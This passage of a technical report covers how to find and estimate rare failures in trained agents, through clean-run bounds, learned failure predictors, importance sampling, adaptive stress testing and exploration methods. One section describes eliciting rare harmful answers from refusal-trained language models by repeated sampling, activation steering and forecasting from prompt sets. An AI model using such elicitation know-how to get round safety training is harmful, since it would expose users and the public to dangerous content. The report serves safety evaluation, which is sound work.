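A model that loses one of two methods for solving equations still solves them all if the other method always works. The loss causes a failure only when the remaining method doesn't work and the lost one would have.

Suppose the common method in the earlier example fails on one prompt in a thousand, where only the less common method works. If the model chooses between methods on these prompts as it does on others, a group of eight answers includes the less common method 94% of the time at the start of training. This falls to 53% once the method's share has dropped to 9%, and to less than 1% at a share of 0.1%. The model can learn to switch methods for such a prompt if it appears early in training, but probably can't if it appears late, and this failure hardly changes its overall success rate.

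The pass@k results don't test this prediction. The problems that Yue and colleagues' models stopped solving after training were also hard for the base model, but they weren't necessarily rare in the training data. A model can also fail on a rare kind of prompt because it has had little training on it, however varied its answers are.

Results on Dragoi and colleagues' altered maths problems give some evidence that entropy control helps when the test differs from training. The model trained with KL-Cov solved 23.3% of these problems at least 80% of the time, about twice the share for the GRPO model, and its accuracy was 28.3% compared with 17.9%. On the algebra test, the KL-Cov model solved 56.3% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO model, but its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. Altered problems are a form of distribution shift, but these results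 don't separate situations that were rare in training from those that never occurred.

Low entropy may also make failures harder to notice. Jin and colleagues found that training with GRPO raised the probabilities a model gave to both its correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when entropy fell further. A model's confidence in an answer is then a weaker sign that the answer is right.

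For the search agent, Verma recorded every query and document, and whether the final answer was correct. On questions about obscure people and things, most failures occurred because the search didn't find the right page, which more varied training wouldn't necessarily fix. On 2Wiki, whose questions require combining several facts, the agent became "lazy" late in training and got worse at following the chain of facts. Verma's suggested remedies include stopping training earlier and controlling entropy. Because all 2Wiki questions are of this kind, the decline shows up in the benchmark's average score, unlike a failure confined to a rare situation.

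## Finding rare failures before deployment

Testing reveals a failure in a rare situation only if that situation arises often enough in the tests. The simplest test is to run the finished agent many times and count its failures. If there are none, the true failure rate could still be above zero, but more runs lower the highest rate that is plausible.

### What clean test runs prove

Suppose an agent fails in a share F of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n test episodes contain no failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this chance is only 5%:

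(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − F) ≈ −3. For small F, log(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

F ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,800 | 1 in 930 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

To claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 episodes, a designer therefore needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the designer needs about 470,000 episodes in total.

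Many evaluations are much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a language model. That result is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The bound also assumes that the designer tests only one agent. Suppose a designer has 100 versions that each fail in 0.1% of episodes, and tests each version in 3,000 episodes. About five will show no failures by luck, but a designer who picks one of them still gets an agent that fails in 0.1% of episodes.

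Finally, the test episodes have to come from the same distribution as deployment. If some situation is 50 times as common in deployment as in the tests, the limit F′ ≤ w · F loosens a bound of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. The tests provide no bound for situations they never contain.

### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for a more efficient way to find failures. They trained agents on two simulated tasks, driving a car around a track without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot standing. The starting condition was the shape of the track in the first task and the robot's initial pose in the second.

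After almost 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have a 6.5% chance of producing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability f(x) that the agent fails from starting condition x. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, since 300,000 episodes would contain only about three falls. Earlier versions of the agent failed more often, so the predictor learned from episodes recorded during the agent's training. Uesato and colleagues left out the early episodes, when the agent failed very often, and used the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. For each episode, the predictor received the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, the amount of random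 noise that exploration had added to the actions.

The search for failures then has three steps:

1. Draw many starting conditions from the usual distribution (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and repeat.

Step 1 takes little compute because it doesn't run the agent. The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to find one failure. The figures are medians for five agents, with the range in brackets.

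| Where the test episodes start | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Starting conditions that led to failure in training | – | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Starting conditions chosen with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

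Rerunning the starting conditions that led to failure in training is simpler but less reliable. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of these conditions led to failure again, although the agent still failed from others. An agent can learn to handle the exact cases it failed on without learning to handle similar ones.

### Estimating the failure rate from difficult cases

The failure rate among deliberately difficult starting conditions is much higher than the ordinary failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

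estimated F = (1/n) · Σ [ p(xᵢ) / t(xᵢ) ] · cᵢ

Here p(x) is the probability of starting condition x in the usual distribution, t(x) is its probability in the tests, and cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in test episode i and 0 otherwise. If the tests make a starting condition 100 times as common as usual, each failure from it counts one hundredth as much.

Suppose 0.1% of starts are difficult, and the agent fails in 10% of those and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The designer runs 1,000 test episodes, half of them from difficult starts, and sees about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 · 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need more than 500,000 episodes to be equally precise.

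Uesato and colleagues draw a start x from the usual distribution and test it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability that the agent fails from x. They test a start with a predicted failure probability of 1% a tenth of the time, and one with a prediction of 0.01% a hundredth of the time. If the predictor were perfect, this choice would give the most precise estimate possible of the agent's failure rate. An imperfect predictor makes the estimate less precise, but it remains unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as f(x) is never zero where the agent can fail.

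Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to be 95% sure that their estimate was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not be used to choose among those 36. The predictor-based method chose a version that failed less than a third as often as a random pick from the 36. Choosing the last version would have been a poor strategy, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

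### When old failures don't predict new ones

The predictor works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final one fails. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product g(x) · h(v), where g depends on the start x and h depends on the agent's version v. A weak version might fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, but from the same kinds of start. The predictor can then learn g from the weak versions. An error in h multiplies every prediction for the final version by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of starts or the proportions in which the tests sample them.

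This assumption fails for a state that no version of the agent visited. The training records contain no successes or failures there, so the prediction depends on how the network generalises from other states. Reducing exploration early makes such gaps more likely, because fewer versions of the agent then depart from the usual trajectories.

An agent can forget how to handle a state that it no longer visits, as in the Frozen T-Maze. The only records of that state may then be successes by earlier versions of the agent, so the predictor will probably rate it as safe.

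Suppose the agent in the example above also always fails in 0.01% of the starts that the designer considers ordinary. This doubles its true failure rate to 2 in 10,000. The 500 ordinary tests have only a 5% chance of including such a start, so the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000 in 95% of evaluations. In the rest, a single failure with a weight of about 2 raises it to 21 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many evaluations, but a single evaluation gives either about half or about ten times the true rate.

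*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the tests produce many failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that random testing is unlikely to find any failures in a practical number of tests. They suggest running both methods in parallel and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

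### Searching for the most likely accident

The predictor chooses only how an episode starts. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second agent that chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, to make the tested system fail. The second agent receives:

- a fixed reward if the system fails
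- a penalty if the run ends without a failure, equal to how far the system was from failing
- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it chooses

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the second agent learns to seek the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. A crash caused by two gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, scores higher than a crash caused by a single gust with a probability of 0.001.

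Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a near collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, so these results aren't accident rates.

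In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system commanded all three to climb at the same rate, so they never separated vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and found 28 where ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. The opposite search found 39 where only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall but had weaknesses of its own, partly because it issued some warnings later to avoid unnecessary ones.

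A search can miss failures that exist because the searching agent may itself explore too little. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that rewarding this agent for likely disturbances can teach it to choose only those, so it never causes a failure. Rewarding it for getting closer to a failure gives it some guidance, but a suitable measure of distance isn't always available. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, a method designed for tasks where rewards give little guidance, and found collisions between a car and a pedestrian that other learning methods missed.

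Better search methods also help. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search Lee and colleagues used. But a search can keep finding the same kind of failure, or accidents that no driver could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

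Stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate how common they are. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) estimates this frequency for automated cars using importance sampling. The method starts from statistics on how people change lanes, makes the simulated drivers riskier, and then reweights the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

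### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

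To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it produces such answers more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but use 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues measure how safety training changed the probability of each token, then push the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there, calculate how quickly it changes with the size of the push, and extrapolate back to the original model. In one test, the model must write a program that compares two secret codes without revealing information through its running time, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality check. This failure usually doesn't occur in 2,000 direct runs. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, their method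 can estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

Importance sampling on the same runs was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the failure always took the same form. For longer pieces, it was sometimes very inaccurate because the altered model didn't always reproduce every form of the failure, another case of under-coverage.

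*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of failure without altering the model. A program generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers that seem likely to fail, divides their weight among the copies, and drops some of the others. For example, it might replace an answer with a weight of 0.01 with ten copies, each with a weight of 0.001, and the model then continues each copy differently. The estimated probability is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. This estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it less precise.

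These three methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, or for prompts from a known distribution. When the danger comes from a rare prompt, a developer has to find or forecast that prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no inputs that produce the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Such an estimate is even weaker evidence of safety than a set of random tests with no failures.

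In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from prompts that a developer hasn't tested. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold, so they fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger n.

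In this example, the developer has tested 1,000 prompts, and the factor is 0.75:

| Number of prompts n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Each forecast depends on only ten of the sampled prompts, so it can change considerably from one test set to another.

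### Checking coverage directly

A designer can also check which states training covered, most simply by counting how often the agent entered each state and tried each action there. Over the last 1,000 training episodes, the always-straight agent in the five-by-five grid would have visited five cells 1,000 times each and the other twenty not at all. The designer should count recent visits separately, because a network may have forgotten what it learned from old ones. Each action needs its own count because 1,000 visits with the same action provide no data on the alternatives.

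Counting doesn't work directly for a robot, because its joints are almost never in exactly the same position twice. A novelty score instead measures how different a state is from those in the training data. The humanoid failure predictor has a form of this built in. It looks up the 32 most similar starts in its records, gives closer ones more weight, and calculates

f(x) = (b + weight of the starts that led to failure) / (2b + weight of all 32 starts)

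where b is a small number that the network learns. With b = 0.01, a start whose neighbours have a total weight of 5 and no failures gets a prediction of 0.2%. A start unlike any in the records has neighbours with almost no weight, so its prediction is close to 50%. The search therefore tries unfamiliar starts before familiar, safe ones.

A high novelty score is a reason to test a state, but it doesn't show that the agent will fail there. The agent may also fail in a state with a low score, because the score is based on features the network learned in training and may not reflect differences that never mattered during training.

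The most direct check is to start the agent in the states of interest, as in the Amidar and relay tests. In the grid, the agent can still reach the goal from 18 of the 20 cells outside the last column. If it always takes the same action in the same cell, one episode from each of those 18 cells is enough to test them all.

This check also reduces the number of episodes needed to apply the rule of three. If a situation arises in 0.1% of episodes, random testing takes about 300,000 episodes to produce it 300 times, while starting the agent in that situation takes 300. If all 300 succeed, the agent's failure rate in that situation is below 1% with 95% confidence. A designer who checks 20 situations and wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together should use 6/n instead of 3/n, because each extra bound increases the chance that at least one is wrong.

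The chosen states have to be realistic and recoverable. Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid's starting poses from another trained agent's runs, leaving out runs that ended in a fall. If the agent needs to remember something, the test also has to supply the information to be remembered. An agent placed halfway through the Frozen T-Maze can't choose the right goal unless it has seen the signal.

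### The distribution behind an estimate

Every failure rate in these evaluations holds only for the distribution the tests assume. The humanoid's rate of 1 in 110,000 applies to one set of starting poses, with nobody pushing the robot. Lee and colleagues assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who follow every instruction after a fixed delay. They judged some of the near collisions to be even less likely than their model predicted, because the model left out early warnings that make pilots more careful.

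Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. In Go, adversaries beat KataGo by creating positions that its ordinary opponents almost never created.

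A designer who knows how the distribution will change can sometimes reuse old tests, if they included every situation that will arise. In the importance sampling example, suppose difficult starts make up 5% of deployment episodes instead of 0.1%. The weight of each failure rises from 0.002 to 0.1, and the same 50 failures give an estimated failure rate of 0.5%. If the designer instead trains the agent on the failures, the old results no longer apply and the agent needs to be tested again.

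## Changes to training that keep rare states covered

To handle a rare state well, an agent has to visit it, try more than one action there and learn accurate values from the results. Most changes to training help with only one or two of these steps.

### Trying neglected actions instead of random ones

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the top right. Unlike the agent in the earlier grid, these agents could move in all four directions. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2, and every other step gave -0.04. In tests, the agents started in the bottom left corner, which they could have reached during training by moving down four times. Their Q-values were kept in a table, so the results don't depend on how a network generalises.

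They compared ε-greedy exploration with a count-based rule, which always takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log t / N(s, a) )

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action. ε-greedy exploration doesn't track these counts, so it can keep repeating the same few detours.

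Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each rule, running each setting 100 times for 1,000 episodes. For each rule, they kept the setting with the best average test return. Agents using either rule quickly found the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, count-based agents reliably found the best route, while ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely between runs.

The best ε was 0.9, the highest value tested, so even a very high fixed level of randomness wasn't enough. The best c, 45, was also extreme. After 10,000 steps, an action that the agent has tried 100 times still has a bonus of 13.7, although no action can be worth more than 2. The agent therefore tries all four actions about equally often in each state, regardless of reward. It can still do well in tests because it drops the bonus there and chooses actions using only its value estimates.

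Coverage explains only part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues also tested two methods that explore with simple randomness but learn from whole episodes. Both did better than ε-greedy Q-learning from the test corner, though not as well as the count-based agents. Q-learning moves a reward back only one step at a time, and the test corner is eight moves from the goal. The agent learns little from a single visit to that corner if the cells on the way to the goal still have poor estimates.

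In another experiment, the start stayed the same, but wind in the tests had a 40% chance of blowing the agent two cells off course. The results were similar.

There is also a theoretical reason to spread visits evenly. Jiang and colleagues cite a bound on how many steps Q-learning needs to make its whole table accurate. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of time the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. If that share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the bound becomes 100 times as large.

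### Exploring where estimates disagree

Counting works in a small grid but not in a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues developed EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) for such tasks. Its network has several output layers, called heads, which start with different random weights and learn from different batches of data. The heads' estimates tend to be similar for familiar actions and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so the program adds a bonus to each action's Q-value based on how much the estimates differ.

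In the earlier example, a greedy agent never tried action Y, which was worth 1, because it estimated Y at 0.6 and X, correctly, at 0.7. Suppose five heads all estimate X at 0.7 but estimate Y at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The mean for Y is still 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the agent adds the standard deviation to the mean as a bonus, Y scores 0.88 and X scores 0.7, so the agent tries Y.

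The bonus must not reward ordinary randomness. An action that randomly gives a reward of 0 or 1 stays unpredictable no matter how many times the agent tries it. Each head therefore predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single number. If all the heads predict the same distribution, even a wide one, their predictions match and the action gets no bonus.

Jiang and colleagues also worried that a network could lose its knowledge of rarely visited states once the agent had a good policy. They ran many copies of the agent in parallel and gave each a different weight on the exploration bonus, so that some copies kept exploring heavily throughout training.

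Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Its median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of the method it builds on. Leaving out either the disagreement bonus or the varied weights lowered the scores. EDE failed to train properly on some games. Its most impressive result, 22.1 on BigFish compared with 3.7 for PPO, needs some caution because they had tuned its settings on that game. On FruitBot, EDE scored 25.7 and PPO scored 26.2.

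On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, changing only the exploration method of an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

These scores show that better exploration can improve performance outside the training levels. They are averages over many levels, so they don't measure how often the agents failed in any particular rare state.

Like the state-by-state schedules and the AdaZero bonus described earlier, EDE can reduce exploration in a familiar state without reducing it elsewhere. But its heads can agree and still be wrong. They share the layers that process the screen, so if those layers had learned to ignore the coloured signal in the Frozen T-Maze, every head could confidently choose the same wrong goal.

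### When colour replaces position

Exploration can also help an agent in states it never reached while exploring. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a cross-shaped grid where the agent has to reach the centre. Training used four versions of the grid, each with its own background colour and starting point. On the blue background, for example, the agent started at the top and had to move down.

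The agent could also move directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next, but the best route never used this move. Once an agent follows only the best routes, each colour always goes with the same action. The agent can then choose actions by colour and ignore its position. This is similar to policy confounding.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on the four versions and tested them on a white background. Across 100 runs, the agents learned the training versions almost perfectly but often failed on white. Their exploration faded as PPO settled on a policy, without a separate rule to reduce it. Agents that kept visiting all four arms on every background learned more slowly but did much better on white. This fits the explanation about colour, although the researchers didn't directly check which parts of the image the network used.

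No action can turn the background white, so the test states are unreachable. Exploration helped by showing the agent that the same colour can require different actions, but it can't guarantee success. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that even an agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state may do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones.

### How Explore-Go works

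The agents that did better on white used Explore-Go, which adds a period of exploration to the start of each training episode:

1. The program picks a random number of steps, k, between 0 and a maximum K.
2. An exploration policy controls the agent for k steps and ignores the task's rewards. It can act at random or look for novel states.
3. The main agent takes over and tries to solve the task from wherever it is, as if the episode had started there. If it has a memory, the program clears it first.
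4. The main agent learns only from the steps after it took over.

Suppose K is 2 and the exploration policy acts at random in the five-by-five grid from the start of the report. The program picks k = 2 in a third of episodes, and in a ninth of those the agent goes up twice and reaches A3. The main agent therefore starts from A3 in about one episode in 27. With ordinary ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.03, it entered A3 once in 10,000 episodes.

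These extra visits would also make a 98% success-rate trigger impossible to meet for an agent that always failed from A3, since it could succeed in at most 96.3% of these episodes.

But Explore-Go doesn't make the main agent try more actions once it gets to A3. At ε = 0.03, the agent takes any particular non-greedy action there once in 100 visits, or about once in 2,700 episodes. That is much better than once in a million, but if ε falls to 0, the agent may still never discover a better action in A3. Explore-Go also can't produce states that the exploration policy can't reach, such as A1.

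### Why coverage isn't enough

Data from the exploratory steps in Explore-Go can teach the agent wrong values, which is a reason to discard them. Suppose the agent has never tried any action in A3 or B4, so all its estimates there are 0. An exploratory move takes it down from A3 to B4, and another takes it up from B4 to A5, where the episode ends without a reward.

Q-learning estimates the value of the first move from the best action it knows in B4. Going down from B4 would reach the goal, but the agent has never tried it. Its estimate for going down from A3 therefore stays at 0, although the true value is 0.9 with γ = 0.9, so the agent has covered A3 without learning what to do there.

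An agent that tries to solve the task from A3 is more likely to follow promising moves to the goal. After it moves down from B4, its estimate for that move can rise to 1. When it then moves down from A3 again, its estimate for A3 can rise to 0.9.

When a network estimates the values, wrong values for some states can also affect others. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the network may fit the wrong values by combining details irrelevant to the task, such as a background colour and a position. This creates a new misleading pattern while the extra data remove an old one.

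They tested these ideas in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The agent has to reach a goal that may be in another room. They trained deep Q-learning agents on 200 versions of the grid and tested them on 200 others whose doorways differed from those in training. No training episode could reach the test states. They ran each method with 20 random seeds and measured value errors over every reachable state.

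Adding a small share of random moves to the replay buffer barely changed training performance. It slightly improved test performance, even though it made the value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go did much better in the tests and had smaller value errors.

Weltevrede and colleagues then compared Explore-Go with the part of EDE that keeps some copies exploring throughout training. To isolate the effect of continuous exploration, they used a count-based bonus instead of disagreement between heads. This method covered more state-action pairs than Explore-Go but had larger value errors and did worse in the tests. Giving all copies a larger exploration bonus also increased coverage, but the agents did worse than with Explore-Go.

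These comparisons don't prove that accuracy caused the difference, because Explore-Go also changes where the agent starts solving the task. Weltevrede and colleagues got stronger evidence by keeping Explore-Go's starting points but adding the exploratory steps to the replay buffer. Value errors rose and test performance fell.

Neither these experiments nor those of Jiang and colleagues used a success-rate trigger. In the five-by-five grid, ε stayed fixed throughout each run, and in Four Rooms it fell over the first eighth of training, regardless of success. A direct test would train one group of agents with such a trigger and another with continued exploration, for the same number of steps, then start both groups from the same rare states and compare how often they fail.

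### Choosing where episodes start

If a simulator can place the agent anywhere, the designer can choose starting states directly, including states that exploration can't reach, such as A1. In the relay experiments described earlier, starting some training episodes from states in the agent's own past made the humanoid much less likely to fail when it took over from another agent.

Giving a situation a larger share of episodes also makes the overall success rate more informative about it. At a 98% success rate, the agent could still fail up to 40% of the time in a situation that makes up 5% of episodes. If the situation made up 20% of episodes, the agent could fail in it at most 10% of the time at the same success rate.

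Measuring success separately in each situation is more efficient. The program can then reduce exploration only where the agent has succeeded often enough, or wait to reduce it anywhere until the agent meets the target in its worst situation. However, the designer has to know which situations to measure, and any left off the list get no protection.

Real robots can't jump to a chosen state. Weltevrede and colleagues mention that Zhu and colleagues trained a separate controller to bring the agent to more varied starting states. Explore-Go also reaches new starting states through ordinary actions, so it needs no special way to place the agent.

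### Making rare events common in a simulator

Changing the start doesn't help with an event that can happen at any time, such as a gust of wind. Frank and colleagues make such events more common in a simulator and correct the learning updates with the importance sampling described earlier. If an event has a true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability p̂, the weights are:

- p / p̂ for a step with the event
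- (1 − p) / (1 − p̂) for a step without it

Suppose an event happens on 0.1% of steps and gives a reward of −100, while every other step gives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. In 1,000 steps of ordinary sampling, there is a 37% chance that the event never happens, in which case the agent estimates the average at 1.

If the simulator raises the rare event's probability to 10%, the agent sees about 100 events in 1,000 steps. Weighting each event by 0.01 and each ordinary step by 1.11 keeps the estimate at 0.899 on average. Ordinary sampling would need about 25 times as many steps for the same precision.

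Frank and colleagues' program also adjusts the probability in each state as it learns. It begins at 50% and moves towards

p̂ = |R| / (|R| + |O|)

where R is how much the rare event contributes to the state's value and O is how much everything else contributes. In the example, R is −0.1 and O is 0.999, so p̂ settles at about 9%. Very rare events can therefore get a lot of practice if they matter enough. The program also keeps p̂ above a small minimum, so an event that looks unimportant early on doesn't disappear from training.

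The method needs the event's true probability, and the event must not depend on the agent's actions. It also estimates the value of a fixed policy and doesn't look for a better one. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* also covers estimating the value of a fixed policy. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states, learning from estimates of the next state's value can need far less data than averaging complete runs.

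*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to Q-learning, which does improve the policy. Its agent manages computing services for mobile users, such as people in moving cars. It decides which nearby server should run a user's service and whether to keep a backup on another. Server failures are rare, so an agent that learns only from ordinary experience may not learn that backups are worth keeping.

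Siew and colleagues make server failures more common in training and use weights to correct for this. They prove that the table version of their method converges to the best policy for the true failure probability. In simulations, it had lower costs than ordinary Q-learning when servers failed.

The correction depends on the designer's estimate of how common the event will be. If an event happens on 0.1% of steps in training but 5% in deployment, weights based on 0.1% undervalue preparing for it, and the agent might skip a backup that would be worth having. The designer should set p to 5% instead.

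### Practising on harder levels

When a program can generate many training levels, it can choose those from which the agent has most to learn. Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, returns more often to levels where the agent's value estimates have recently been most wrong. Jiang and colleagues list test scores for PLR alongside those for PPO, the method it builds on:

| Procgen game | PPO | PPO with PLR |
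|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 27.9 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 8.9 |

PLR scored higher in all four games, but its StarPilot results varied so much between runs that the gain there is uncertain. Like EDE's scores, these are averages, so they don't show failures in rare states.

Large value errors are useful for choosing training levels only if the agent can learn from them. If the agent never earns a reward in a level, its value estimates may settle correctly at 0, and PLR is then unlikely to select that level again. Choosing levels by regret avoids this in principle, because regret stays high as long as a better policy could succeed, but the program has to estimate what the best policy would earn.

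An adversary can search for difficult situations more aggressively, but this doesn't guarantee coverage either. The Go programs described earlier learned to beat the attacks they trained against and then lost to new variants. A curriculum also can't include a situation that the level generator never produces.

### Handing over in unfamiliar states

No training method covers every state, so a designer can add a fallback for unfamiliar ones. The fallback might be a simpler controller, a human operator or a safe stop. The program switches to the fallback when a warning signal, such as disagreement between heads or a novelty score, passes a threshold.

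Suppose 5% of deployment episodes contain a situation where the agent always fails, and it never fails in the others. The warning signal detects 90% of these situations and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary episodes. The fallback fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

0.05 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2) + 0.95 · 0.01 · 0.2 ≈ 1.6%

instead of 5%. If the signal detects only half of the difficult situations, the failure rate is 3.2%.

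Detecting failures is the weak point, since the agents' value estimates did not reliably predict them in the humanoid, Amidar and Go experiments described earlier. Designers should therefore test a warning signal on actual failures, because a signal that detects strange-looking states may miss familiar-looking ones where the agent acts badly.

The handover also has to come early enough. A car can often slow down when its program's confidence is low, but a robot that is already falling can't stop safely. Weltevrede and colleagues mention a different approach by Zisselman and colleagues, in which the agent explores during the test to reach states where it can solve the task confidently. This requires an environment where a few exploratory moves do no harm.

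### What continued exploration costs

All these methods use time that the agent could spend practising the usual task. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues set Explore-Go's maximum to 50 exploratory steps, so the main agent discards up to 25 steps per episode on average. If it discards 25 steps and then needs 25 more to reach the goal, it learns from only half its experience. The comparisons in Four Rooms count the discarded steps, so Explore-Go did better in the tests despite learning from less data. Performance got worse when the maximum was too low to produce varied starts or so high that it left little time for the task.

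PPO with Explore-Go did worse than PPO alone in the training versions of Four Rooms but better in the tests, so a designer who looks only at training performance would reject the better agent. In that experiment, PPO also needed a second agent to do the exploring, which adds computation. EDE with five heads ran about 2.4 times slower than the method it builds on.

Explore-Go doesn't clearly help in every task. In a first-person maze with four goal positions in training and 14 in testing, it clearly improved test performance. When the agent learned from images on two robot control tasks, Explore-Go clearly helped in only one. When the agent received direct measurements of the robot's position, the improvement was small and may have been due to chance.

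Random moves also lower the success rate during training. That alone is no reason to stop exploring, because the designer can switch a Q-learning agent to its greedy policy before release. The switch is harder with methods such as PPO, because they train the policy's randomness too.

On real equipment, exploration can cause damage. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and has four actions to choose from, one of which would break something in 1% of the states it visits. With ε = 0.01, it would break something about once an hour, even if its greedy action were always safe.

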